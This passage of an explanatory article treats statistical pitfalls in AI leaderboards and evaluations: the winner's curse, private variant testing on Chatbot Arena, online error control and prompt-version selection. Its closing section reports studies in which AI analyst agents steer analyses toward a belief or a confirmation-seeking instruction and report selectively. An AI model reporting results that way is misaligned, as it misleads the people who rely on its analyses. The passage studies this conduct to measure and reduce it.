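The developer can remove the excess by running the winner on 1,000 fresh items and reporting only that score, which will be 50% on average. Pooling the old and new results removes only half of the excess.

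### Inflated leaders on public benchmarks

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the excess on 14 public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they drew a random sample of tasks, ranked the models again on that sample, and compared the winner's score on the sample with its score on the full benchmark. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the differences and scaled the result to the benchmark's full size. Each sample had fewer draws than the benchmark has tasks, because full-sized samples would make tiny gaps between nearly equal models look more reliable than they are.

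On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test with 500 tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that selection inflated this score by 0.9 points. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven. As a check, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

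They also found that 13 models on SWE-bench Verified scored too close to the leaders to be distinguished from them. If 13 equally good models had independent results, the winner's score would be about 3 points too high. The estimate of 0.9 points is much lower, probably in large part because the models tend to solve the same tasks.

This correction covers only the models on the leaderboard. If a developer tried 27 variants and submitted one, the other 26 are missing from the data, and resampling the tasks cannot account for them.

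### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few developers could test several unreleased variants there at once and choose which one to make public. The other variants' scores never appeared on the leaderboard.

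From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues sampled Arena's comparisons and asked each anonymous model who had trained it. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before Llama 4's release, ten from Google and seven from Amazon, but none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 variants on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding. After testing the 27 variants, Meta made one model public, which ranked second.

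Singh and colleagues estimated the advantage by simulating a developer whose variants differed in true quality. Keeping the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points. Elsewhere the paper gives a larger figure of about 100 points for ten variants.

They also ran an experiment on the real site, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

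Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It also noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. The 17-point gap was only about 1.1 standard errors, so it was probably chance. But if the gap was chance, it supports Singh and colleagues' argument, because a developer who kept the higher-scoring copy would have gained four places without improving the model.

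The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had arbitrarily chosen the spread of quality in their simulation. It put the gain from 50 tests with 3,000 votes at about 11 points, and said the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

Much of this disagreement comes from combining luck with real differences between variants. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues' formula gives 17.7 points, but it uses the upper limit √(2 ln *k*). The exact average for 50 independent results is about 14 points, close to Arena's 11. The much larger figures arise only when the variants really differ. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best observed score would then be about 47 points above the average, with about 43 points from real differences and 4 from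 luck.

Singh and colleagues call the whole 47-point increase a bias. For someone choosing a model, only 4 of those points are an error, and Arena is right that finding the best variant is useful. The other 43 points matter to someone comparing companies, because a company that tries 50 variants can outrank a slightly better company that tries only one. Those points also reflect only the preferences of Arena's voters, and the variant they prefer may not be better at other work.

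New votes gradually reduce the excess in a score that is due to luck. If the votes from private testing remain in the score, a model with 3,000 of them needs 3,000 new votes to halve the excess and 27,000 to reduce it to a tenth.

In its reply, Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it planned to label the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule from September 18, 2025. If Arena has tested a model anonymously before its release, it now marks the score "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. Readers can tell from the label that a score may change, but not how many variants the developer tried.

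### Submitting copies openly

A developer can benefit from extra attempts even if every model is public. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that Arena's ranking method rewards companies for submitting copies of a model that has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first. Each copy gets its own votes, which gives the company another chance to be lucky. Adding a copy also changes which opponents the other models face, but this effect is small when there are many votes. The models on Arena were close enough for luck to matter. The top model had only a 58% chance of winning a vote against the one in 20th place.

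Hays and colleagues propose that each company also rank its own models. If the votes contradict the company's order, the models involved all receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company submits two copies of a model and ranks copy A above copy B. If B scores higher by luck, the rule lowers it to A's score, and otherwise nothing changes. The company's best score is therefore always A's, as it would be without the second copy.

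In simulations, this rule made the overall ranking more accurate, even when companies made some mistakes about their own models. The rule applies only to models in the public ranking, so it doesn't address private variants that never appear there.

### New models without end

A leaderboard with 20 models has 190 pairs to compare, and a 21st model adds 20 more. Arena added models to one or more of its leaderboards on 17 days in October 2026. An operator that keeps adding models can't divide a 5% error budget by the total number of comparisons, because there is no final total.

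Gao and colleagues describe one way to reserve part of the budget for future models. The initial leaderboard and each later addition get separate shares, which add up to at most 5%. For example, an operator could assign 2.5 percentage points to the initial leaderboard and give the *v*th addition a share of the rest proportional to 1/*v*². The first new model would get 1.5 points, the tenth 0.015 and the hundredth 0.00015.

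The betting tests described earlier handle the very small later shares well because capital compounds. For a gap of the same size, the hundredth model would need roughly three times as much testing as the first. The guarantee holds only if outside events, such as a company's release schedule, decide which models join, rather than the results already on the leaderboard. Gao and colleagues used the whole budget on the initial leaderboard in their experiments, so they did not measure how much extra testing this reserve requires in practice.

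This method limits the family-wise error rate, the chance of making even one false claim. A less strict target is the false discovery rate, the expected share of claims that are false. Methods that control it can use looser thresholds as true findings accumulate.

Foster and Stine introduced alpha-investing, the first such method for an endless series of tests, in 2008, according to *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023). The operator starts with a budget of, say, 5 percentage points and risks part of it on each claim. A test at the 1% level uses up about 1 point if the result is not significant, but a significant result adds as many as 5 points to the budget. The operator can continue testing indefinitely if significant differences keep turning up, but otherwise the budget gradually runs out.

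Alpha-investing controls a quantity closely related to the false discovery rate. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) proves that a broad class of such methods controls the false discovery rate itself if the p-values for true null hypotheses are independent of the others. Comparisons on a leaderboard break this condition because they share models. If a new model has a lucky run, it will look too good in all 20 of its comparisons.

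A method based on e-values does not need independence. The operator first chooses shares *γ*₁, *γ*₂ and so on that add up to 1. If *R* earlier claims have passed, claim number *t* passes when its e-value reaches

1/(*α* × *γ*ₜ × (*R* + 1)).

The threshold becomes easier to reach as more claims pass. If claim *t* is false but passes, it makes up at most 1/(*R* + 1) of all the claims that pass. Because its e-value reached the threshold, this fraction is at most *αγ*ₜ times the e-value. The e-value of a false claim averages at most 1, so claim *t* adds at most *αγ*ₜ to the false discovery rate, and all the claims together add at most *α*. This bound holds however the claims are related.

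Later work combines or relaxes these rules. *e-GAI* (2025) builds alpha-investing on e-values, and *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (2024) drops the usual requirement that each decision use only the evidence available at the time.

### Which error rate suits a leaderboard

For a published ranking, the family-wise error rate is the better target. Suppose an operator declares 170 of the 190 pairwise differences among 20 models significant while keeping the false discovery rate at 5%, which allows eight or nine false claims on average. Most of the 170 differences are between models that are far apart, where mistakes are unlikely, so the false claims will mostly concern closely ranked models, possibly including the top two. An operator could even add ten obviously weak models, which would contribute 200 easy true claims and so allow about ten more false ones.

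The false discovery rate suits a search for leads that someone will check afterwards. A researcher who scans the 300 or so lines on AI Watchman can accept that one in ten alerts is false if they then rerun the prompts 100 times. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses a 10% limit for AI agents that search another model for unusual behaviors.

Neither rate fully protects readers who filter a leaderboard. Even if the overall false discovery rate is 5%, the rate among claims about, say, open-weight models may be higher. *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) studies methods that let a user select any group of claims and then give a lower limit on how many of them are true. With 95% probability, the limits are correct for every group at once, including groups the user has not yet thought of.

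### Neighboring ranks that the data cannot separate

Many gaps between neighboring models are too small for the benchmark that produced them. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measures this by calculating how many items a benchmark would need to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of the size displayed. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the score difference on one item and *δ* is the gap, the number is

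*N*\* = (2.80 × *σ*/*δ*)².

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. Kotawala calls a pair unresolved if the benchmark has fewer than *N*\* items.

The first data set covers five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gives 40 pairwise comparisons. All seven comparisons with gaps of up to 2 points were unresolved, as were four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All comparisons with larger gaps were resolved. The second data set covers the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and includes only comparisons between each model and the one ranked just below it.

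| Requirement | Unresolved among 40 pairs | Unresolved among 9 neighboring pairs on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One planned test per pair | 11 | 4 |
| Corrected for the number of pairs | 14 | 4 |
| Valid at every look | 14 | 5 |
| Adjusted for clustering by subject | Not calculated | 6 |

An unresolved gap can still be statistically significant, because significance requires a gap of only 1.96 standard errors, while resolving it requires 2.80. Of the four MMLU-Pro pairs in the first row, three have gaps below a quarter of a point and are not significant. The fourth, between ranks 8 and 9, has a gap of 0.86 points and a p-value of about 0.007. This is significant for a single comparison but slightly above the 0.0056 threshold after a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons.

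The gap between ranks 5 and 6, the extra pair in the third row, appears to be significant even with repeated looks. Kotawala writes that it fails the stricter threshold for repeated looks, but the reported increase in *N*\* implies a threshold of about 3.3 standard errors, and the gap is about 4.0. The gap appears to fall short only of the extra margin needed for an 80% chance of detection.

The last row depends on what the ranking is supposed to measure. The models at ranks 4 and 5 are 6.6 points apart, and 432 independent questions would be enough to detect this gap. But the gap comes mainly from certain subjects, so if the 14 subjects are a sample of many possible subjects, detecting it would take 13,621 questions, more than the test has. A reader who cares only about these 14 subjects doesn't need this adjustment. The number of unresolved pairs also depends on how the questions are grouped.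 Other nonrandom groupings left between five and nine pairs unresolved.

Kotawala's results support reporting tiers instead of exact ranks at the top of a leaderboard, but they do not show that the models within a tier are equal.

### Learning from a test's scores

On a live leaderboard, developers can see each score before they prepare the next submission. This can produce much larger errors than the winner's curse, which describes the case where a developer prepares all the variants in advance.

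Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone uploads 100 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 54%. The person can do better by using all 100 scores. They reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, which brings those sets above 50%, and then answer each question by majority vote among the 100 sets. The combined answers will score about 60% on this test, but their accuracy on new questions is still 50%. The person doesn't need to see the correct answers, because the scores provide enough information about them.

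In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout as a defense. The developer has a training set and queries a model's performance on a second, hidden set. If the model's results on the two sets are close, the system returns only the training result, so the developer learns almost nothing new about the hidden set. If they differ by more than a randomly varied threshold, the system returns the hidden result with some noise added and counts the query toward a fixed limit. The developer can therefore query the hidden set many times, as long as few of the queries expose overfitting.

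Blum and Hardt's Ladder, from the same year, is simpler and was designed for leaderboards. A new submission gets a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin; otherwise, the system repeats the old score. Most of the 100 random submissions in the example would then reveal nothing, but developers with small but real improvements would also get no feedback.

Evidence from older machine-learning benchmarks is more reassuring than these attacks suggest. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had used for years, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. Gains on the old test set corresponded to slightly larger gains on the new one, whereas they should have shrunk if researchers had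 mainly been fitting the old test set. They concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were harder.

Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 Kaggle competitions in which entrants could repeatedly check their scores on one set of data but were ranked at the end on another. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Ordinary competitors submit changes they expect to help, not random answers designed to extract information, and their models tend to make similar mistakes. Both facts reduce the effect of reusing a test.

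Language models add a different problem because their training data may include the test questions or close imitations of them. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K. Some model families scored several points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models showed little or no drop.

New questions similar to the old ones can detect memorized answers, but not training aimed at a particular style of test. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the same source, rose by up to 112% in relative terms. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 66.5% without the Arena data and 65.9% with the largest amount. Arena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had scored ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show how much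 a model would gain on the live leaderboard. Still, the model improved greatly on one kind of test without improving on another, and fresh prompts from the same source would not have revealed this.

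## Choosing among prompt versions

Developers can raise a score by adapting a model to a fixed test, and operators can also change the score by changing the test. A prompt version is one wording and format of the instructions given to the model in an evaluation. Operators have good reasons to revise a prompt, for example when the model misunderstood the task or answered in a form that the scoring script couldn't read. This becomes a problem when operators use the results to decide whether to revise the prompt and which version to display.

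### How a prompt filter selects a result

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a model gives worse medical advice to people who write in Spanish. The first prompt version shows no difference from English. The operator notices that the instructions are vague, rewrites them and reruns the test, but still finds no difference. The operator then adds an example to the prompt, finds a gap with a p-value of 0.03, and stops revising. The dashboard's menu of prompt versions defaults to the latest one, so visitors see a significant gap.

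The operator looked for faults in the prompt only when the results showed no gap, and would have kept the first version if it had shown one. This is optional stopping with prompt versions in place of batches of data, even if every revision improved the prompt. If the operator also removes the old versions from the menu, visitors can't tell that other versions were tried.

Readers can search through specifications in the same way. A specification is a full set of choices, including the model, prompt, sampling settings, exclusions and statistical test. A reader who changes the filters until a pattern appears and then links to that view has tried many specifications but shares only one.

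In their opinion article *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) use the term to mean adjusting prompts until a language model gives the desired output. They also coined "PARKing", short for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". The article presents no data and advises researchers to avoid language models for most data analysis.

Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept. In eight of the 27, the researchers had refined a prompt by informal trial and error, comparing the output with reference data such as human labels. This is much safer than revising a prompt until the results support a hypothesis. But as Desai and colleagues point out, testing a few variants identifies only the best of an arbitrary set.

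### Twenty versions and no effect

Suppose an operator compares two equally good models under 20 prompt versions and tests the gap at the 5% level each time. If the 20 results are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, the same as for 20 looks at separate data. An operator who keeps revising the prompt until the gap is significant has a better than even chance of getting there by the 14th version. If the operator counts only a significant lead for one particular model, the chance over 20 versions is 40%.

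In practice, results from different prompt versions are seldom independent. The versions usually share the same test items, so a selection of items that happens to favor a model raises its score under every wording. The table shows how correlation between the results lowers the risk, assuming that the results are normally distributed and that every pair of versions has the same correlation.

| Versions tried | Independent results | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
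|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% | 16% |
| 100 | 99% | 78% | 22% |

Even when the correlation between versions' results is 0.9, trying 20 versions triples the false positive rate. An operator who has kept all the results can estimate this correlation, but a reader who sees only one version can't.

In this example the versions differ only by luck, so the false result would probably disappear in new runs on new items. But wording can also have real effects. Suppose two models are equal on average over all reasonable wordings, while the true gap varies from one wording to another with a standard deviation of 2 points. The most favorable of 20 wordings would then give the first model a lead of about 3.7 points. This lead would persist however many times the test was rerun with that wording, because the first model really does score higher with it,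 even though it is not better overall.

### The anchoring study

Vaccaro ran an experiment to show how far such choices can move a conclusion. Its subject was anchoring, the tendency of people to give higher estimates after seeing a high number and lower ones after seeing a low number. Psychologists have replicated this effect many times in humans. Vaccaro tested it in language models under every combination of six choices:

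- nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama)
- three system prompts, which gave the model a human-like persona, offered it an incentive or were absent
- three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer
- three ways of presenting the anchor
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers, which either kept or removed them

Multiplying these gives 2,430 specifications. For each one, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if it pulls estimates towards itself. Humans typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore have picked a defensible specification to report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

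The range alone does not show that anchoring in language models is an illusion. Part of it may reflect real differences, since some models may be prone to anchoring and others not, and an anchor may work on one question and fail on another. Chance also widens the range, because the extremes of 2,430 noisy results lie far apart even when the true effect is the same in all of them. Vaccaro presents the study as an illustration and takes no position on whether the models show anchoring. The study does establish that readers would have learned very little from a single reported specification.

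### Three models that agree

Researchers often answer doubts about a finding by repeating the test on other models. Vaccaro points out that this check is also open to selection. From the anchoring results, someone could truthfully write that three models from different families all showed human-like anchoring, and readers would think the finding was robust without knowing that most of the other specifications gave a different result.

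Such selection can greatly increase the chance of false positives. Suppose a researcher tests three model families with three models each, no model has a real effect, and the researcher tries 20 independent prompt versions on every model. The researcher then has 60 chances per family to find a significant result in the desired direction. The probability of finding at least one is 78% in any given family and 48% in all three. With one model per family and one prompt chosen in advance, the probability of finding such a result in all three families would have been about 1 in 64,000.

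Agreement between models is good evidence when the researcher names the models beforehand and reports the results for all of them. Vaccaro contrasts committing to three models in advance with testing six and reporting only the three that "worked", although both approaches could produce identical charts.

### How much wording matters

How much an operator can gain from choosing a prompt depends on how sensitive models are to wording. The best-known measurements are now dated. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, spacing and capital letters, on 53 tasks. With ten formats per task, the best and worst differed by a median of 7.5 percentage points. The largest difference, for Llama 2 13B, was 76 points.

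Changing the prompt format could also reverse a comparison between models. When one of two Llama 2 models led the other by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that it would trail by at least 2 points under another. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. A significance test on 1,000 items accounts for chance variation in which items were sampled, but not for the choice of format.

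Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, replied that rigid scoring causes much of this sensitivity. Many evaluations check which permitted option the model assigns the highest probability, or search its output for a fixed pattern, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counts as wrong. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, this change in scoring cut the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates from 28 points to half a point. The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models.

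Hua and colleagues' results on mathematics problems support the explanation. The conventional scoring script for those problems already recognized equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. But the improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.50 when the same four models were compared. Hua and colleagues report a rise to 0.90, but that figure covers seven models. Human checkers found that whether the answer was correct depended on the template for 27% of the questions they examined, though these changes mostly canceled out in the averages.

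Using a language model as the judge adds another prompt to choose. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment with four models and five paraphrases of the judge's instructions. When the judge graded answers to reading questions for correctness, 43% of rank positions changed between paraphrases, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. Each ranking used only 100 answers per model, so small changes in the judge's decisions could reorder close models. Still, an operator who follows Hua and colleagues' advice should fix the judge's prompt as carefully as the model's.

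Newer models are still sensitive to changes in the prompt, though less so to ordinary rewording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in popular benchmarks without changing their meaning. The table gives the drop in accuracy from the original questions to the worst alteration of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
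|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and split words | 6.5 points | 9.3 points | 9.4 points |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added text, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The last row is the most relevant here because an operator chooses between sensible wordings, not between clean and misspelled ones. A single alteration changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret because any swap between two models with similar scores counts as a change. Romanou and colleagues also ran each condition only once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from chance variation in the output.

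*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that prompt wording had small effects on scores and the choice of judge had large ones. On MMLU, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt versions. On a safety benchmark, wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score, while the choice among three judges accounted for 44%. Another 12% came from wordings that affected some judges differently from others.

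With sound scoring, rewording a prompt usually moves a recent model's average score by a few points at most. That is far too little to produce Fable 5's 20-point lead on Mercor's leaderboard, but enough to reorder neighboring models at the top of most rankings.

### Wrong conclusions from automatic labels

The risk is greater when a language model labels the data and a researcher then tests a hypothesis on the labels. A dashboard does this if it uses a model to sort answers into categories such as "left-leaning" or "evasive" and then compares groups. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the resulting conclusions are wrong.

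Baumann and colleagues took 37 labeling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models labeled the texts, with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, first with human labels and then with each model's labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels gave a significant difference where the human labels gave none, missed a difference found with the human labels, or reversed its direction.

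For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. In 68.3% of the cases with a real difference, some combination gave a significant result in the opposite direction. Someone who wanted a particular conclusion could usually get it by choosing among combinations that look reasonable.

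Even with the best models, honest researchers who chose a prompt at random would reach a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. This figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. For GPT-4o, the false positive rate was 26%. Completely random labels gave false positives only 8% of the time, so noise can't be the main cause. A model produces a false difference when it mislabels one group's texts more often than the other's, for example because it misreads irony that one party's supporters use more. Labeling more texts makes this kind of false result more statistically significant.

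Some of these errors are minor. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, Baumann and colleagues count a false positive, although the two sets of labels barely disagree. The error rate was highest near the significance threshold, at nearly 70%, but it stayed high further away, so borderline cases explain only part of the problem.

Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt design accounts for less than 1% of the explained variance in these errors. Wording could still matter, because their regression explained only 15% of the total variance and described prompts only by whether they included examples and how detailed they were. Two equally detailed paraphrases that led to opposite conclusions would have looked identical in that analysis.

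Collecting some human labels helps reduce false positives. When Baumann and colleagues used 100 human labels and ignored the model's, the false positive rate was about 10%, but such a small sample misses many real differences. Statistical methods that correct the model's labels using human ones bring the false positive rate down to its nominal level, but they can raise the rate of missed differences by as much as 60 percentage points.

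### Averaging over a set of prompts

The simplest remedy is to define a set of prompt versions in advance, run them all and report the average. With 20 versions, this gives one test instead of 20, with a false positive rate of 5% regardless of how correlated the versions are. The operator can also publish the lowest score in the set, which is more useful than the average if a single failure would be serious.

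Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data to explain why repeating one prompt is not a substitute for using several. Three simulated models rate 120 short texts with four versions of the same instructions, five times each. Repeated ratings by one model with one version agree closely, with a reliability of about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But if the ratings should also hold for other suitable models and versions, the reliability of a single rating is only 0.74. Five repeats with the same model and version raise it to 0.78. Four ratings from two models with two versions each raise it to 0.88, at a slightly lower cost.

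The exact figures depend on how much variation Kishore put into the simulation, but the reasoning applies more generally. Averaging reduces only the kinds of variation that the average includes, so an error shared by all the models and prompts remains. Kishore made all three simulated models favor longer texts. They were still highly reliable and agreed closely with human raters, and the bias showed up only in a separate test of the effect of length.

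An average over ten fixed prompts measures exactly how the model performs on those ten, but readers usually also want to know how it would perform with other reasonable wordings.

### Prompts as a random factor

A hierarchical model addresses this broader question by treating the tested prompts as a sample from a larger population of wordings. In a simplified version of Messing's model, the score on item *i* with prompt *v* is

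*Y*ᵢᵥ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵥ + *e*ᵢᵥ,

where *μ* is the average over all items and prompts, *a*ᵢ is how easy the item is, *b*ᵥ is the effect of the prompt, and *e*ᵢᵥ is everything else, including luck. Suppose the prompt effects have a standard deviation of *τ*, and the scores for any one prompt have a standard deviation of *σ*. If the operator divides *n* items equally among *V* prompts, the standard error of the average is

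√(*σ*²/*n* + *τ*²/*V*).

The second term shrinks only if the operator adds prompts. For example, if the pass rate is near 50%, *σ* is about 50 points. If *τ* is 2 points, the conventional standard error for one prompt and 10,000 items is 0.5 points, but the correct one is 2.1 points. Dividing the same 10,000 items among ten prompts reduces the correct standard error to 0.8 points without any extra runs.

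Ignoring the second term does more harm as data accumulate. With one prompt and 1,000 items, a conventional 95% interval contains the average over all prompts 78% of the time. With 10,000 items it does so only 37% of the time, because the interval has narrowed around the result for one wording. Adding runs to a dashboard every week with an unchanged prompt makes the estimate for that prompt more precise but provides no information about other prompts.

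Messing proposes running a small pilot study to find out which choices contribute most to the error, then spending the full evaluation's budget on those choices. On the safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

This approach has two weaknesses. First, nobody can estimate *τ* accurately from only a few prompts. In Kishore's example with four versions, the estimated variance between prompts was 0.05, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 1.00. Kishore recommends six to ten versions. Second, the model assumes that the tested prompts are typical of the population, but nobody draws prompts at random. Usually one person writes them or one language model paraphrases them. Romanou and colleagues suspect that paraphrases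 by a language model may be unusually easy for other models to understand, which would make wording seem less important than it is.

### Specification curves

A specification curve shows the individual results that an average hides. It plots the outcome of every specification in a defined set, from smallest to largest. A panel below the curve marks the choices behind each point, so readers can see, for example, that all the negative results come from one scoring rule. Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed the underlying idea in 2016 as multiverse analysis, which means running every reasonable combination of choices and reporting all the results.

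A curve with many significant points can still arise by chance, because the specifications share data. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson therefore added a test of the whole curve. To compare two models, an analyst could swap the models' results on a randomly chosen half of the items, using the same swaps in every specification, and recalculate the curve. Repeating this thousands of times shows what curves look like when the models are interchangeable. If six of 20 prompt versions give a significant lead in the real data, and 12% of the shuffled curves have at least six such leads, the p-value for the whole set is 0.12. The shuffling preserves the correlation between versions, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it.

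The curve shows how much the conclusion depends on the choices in the set. Its median is not necessarily the best estimate. If an analyst includes ten variants of a poor scoring rule and one good rule, the poor variants determine the median. A specification at the edge of the curve is not necessarily wrong, since the most careful analysis may give an unusual result.

### Who decides which specifications are defensible

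All three remedies depend on a list of acceptable specifications, and whoever writes the list influences the result. Listing near-identical prompts makes any finding look robust, while including confusing ones can hide a real effect. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a dispute among psychologists on this point. Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad argue that most multiverse analyses never justify their alternatives, and that without this justification an analysis can become a "black hole". Other researchers have responded by asking independent raters which alternatives are equivalent.

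Kishore and Messing agree that all prompt versions should measure the same thing. Kishore treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument, and says two experts should confirm that the versions are equivalent before data collection begins. But Kishore recommends varying the output format, while Messing requires the answer format to stay the same. Hua and colleagues traced much of the measured sensitivity to answers in unexpected formats, so an operator who lets the format vary will report a larger effect of wording than one who doesn't.

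The operator of a dashboard normally writes the list of prompt versions and may have a stake in the result. The operator can reduce this problem by asking outsiders to approve the list or by publishing it before the first run. Vaccaro recommends registering the whole set of specifications together with the rule for combining their results. If the operator also publishes the results for each version, readers can recalculate the outcome without the versions they reject.

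### AI agents as analysts

Writing and running hundreds of specifications used to take a research team months. AI agents now do it in hours, which makes both multiverse analysis and selective reporting much easier. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents independently tested six hypotheses about a stock market data set. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. The agents disagreed about as much as human research teams had in an earlier study, and reviewing one another's work hardly reduced the disagreement.

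A user's instructions can change the results. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave agents three data sets, each with a hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate. One hypothesis was that soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible, others that it was plausible, and others to search for support. Another model checked all 4,946 runs and rejected a third as invalid. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the data set, with the most strongly confirmation-seeking instructions than with the most skeptical ones. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

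Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving an AI agent a belief can be enough to shift the result it reports. They gave agents opposing views on four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and asked them all to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 for its report. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap widened as they decided which models to try next, and widened again when they chose which one to report.

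For example, two agents both found a small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with an anti-immigration view took it as consistent evidence. The other attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Either response is defensible, but the agents, like the operator who revised the prompt, looked for faults only in unwelcome results.

An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports. For 78% of a sample of 40 reports, most of the human experts who assessed the report found no major error. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship, the opposing beliefs still produced a gap, though a smaller one. An analysis by one agent took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, or less than 2 cents per specification.

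Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on the agent and the setup. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes two coding agents instructed to choose the defensible result closest to the hypothesis. Their estimates barely changed, but one agent changed its overall verdict, so in that case the selection affected the interpretation more than the numbers.

### Measuring the spread with agents

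Miao and colleagues propose using the same agents to measure how unusual a reported result is. Their m-value is the counterpart of a p-value for the choice of analysis. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and considers other data that might have occurred, whereas an m-value keeps the data fixed and considers other analyses that someone might have run. For a reported result *t*, it is

*m* = 2 × min{P(*T* ≤ *t*), P(*T* ≥ *t*)},

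where *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those without major errors. If 2% of such analyses give a gap at least as large as the reported one, the m-value is 0.04.

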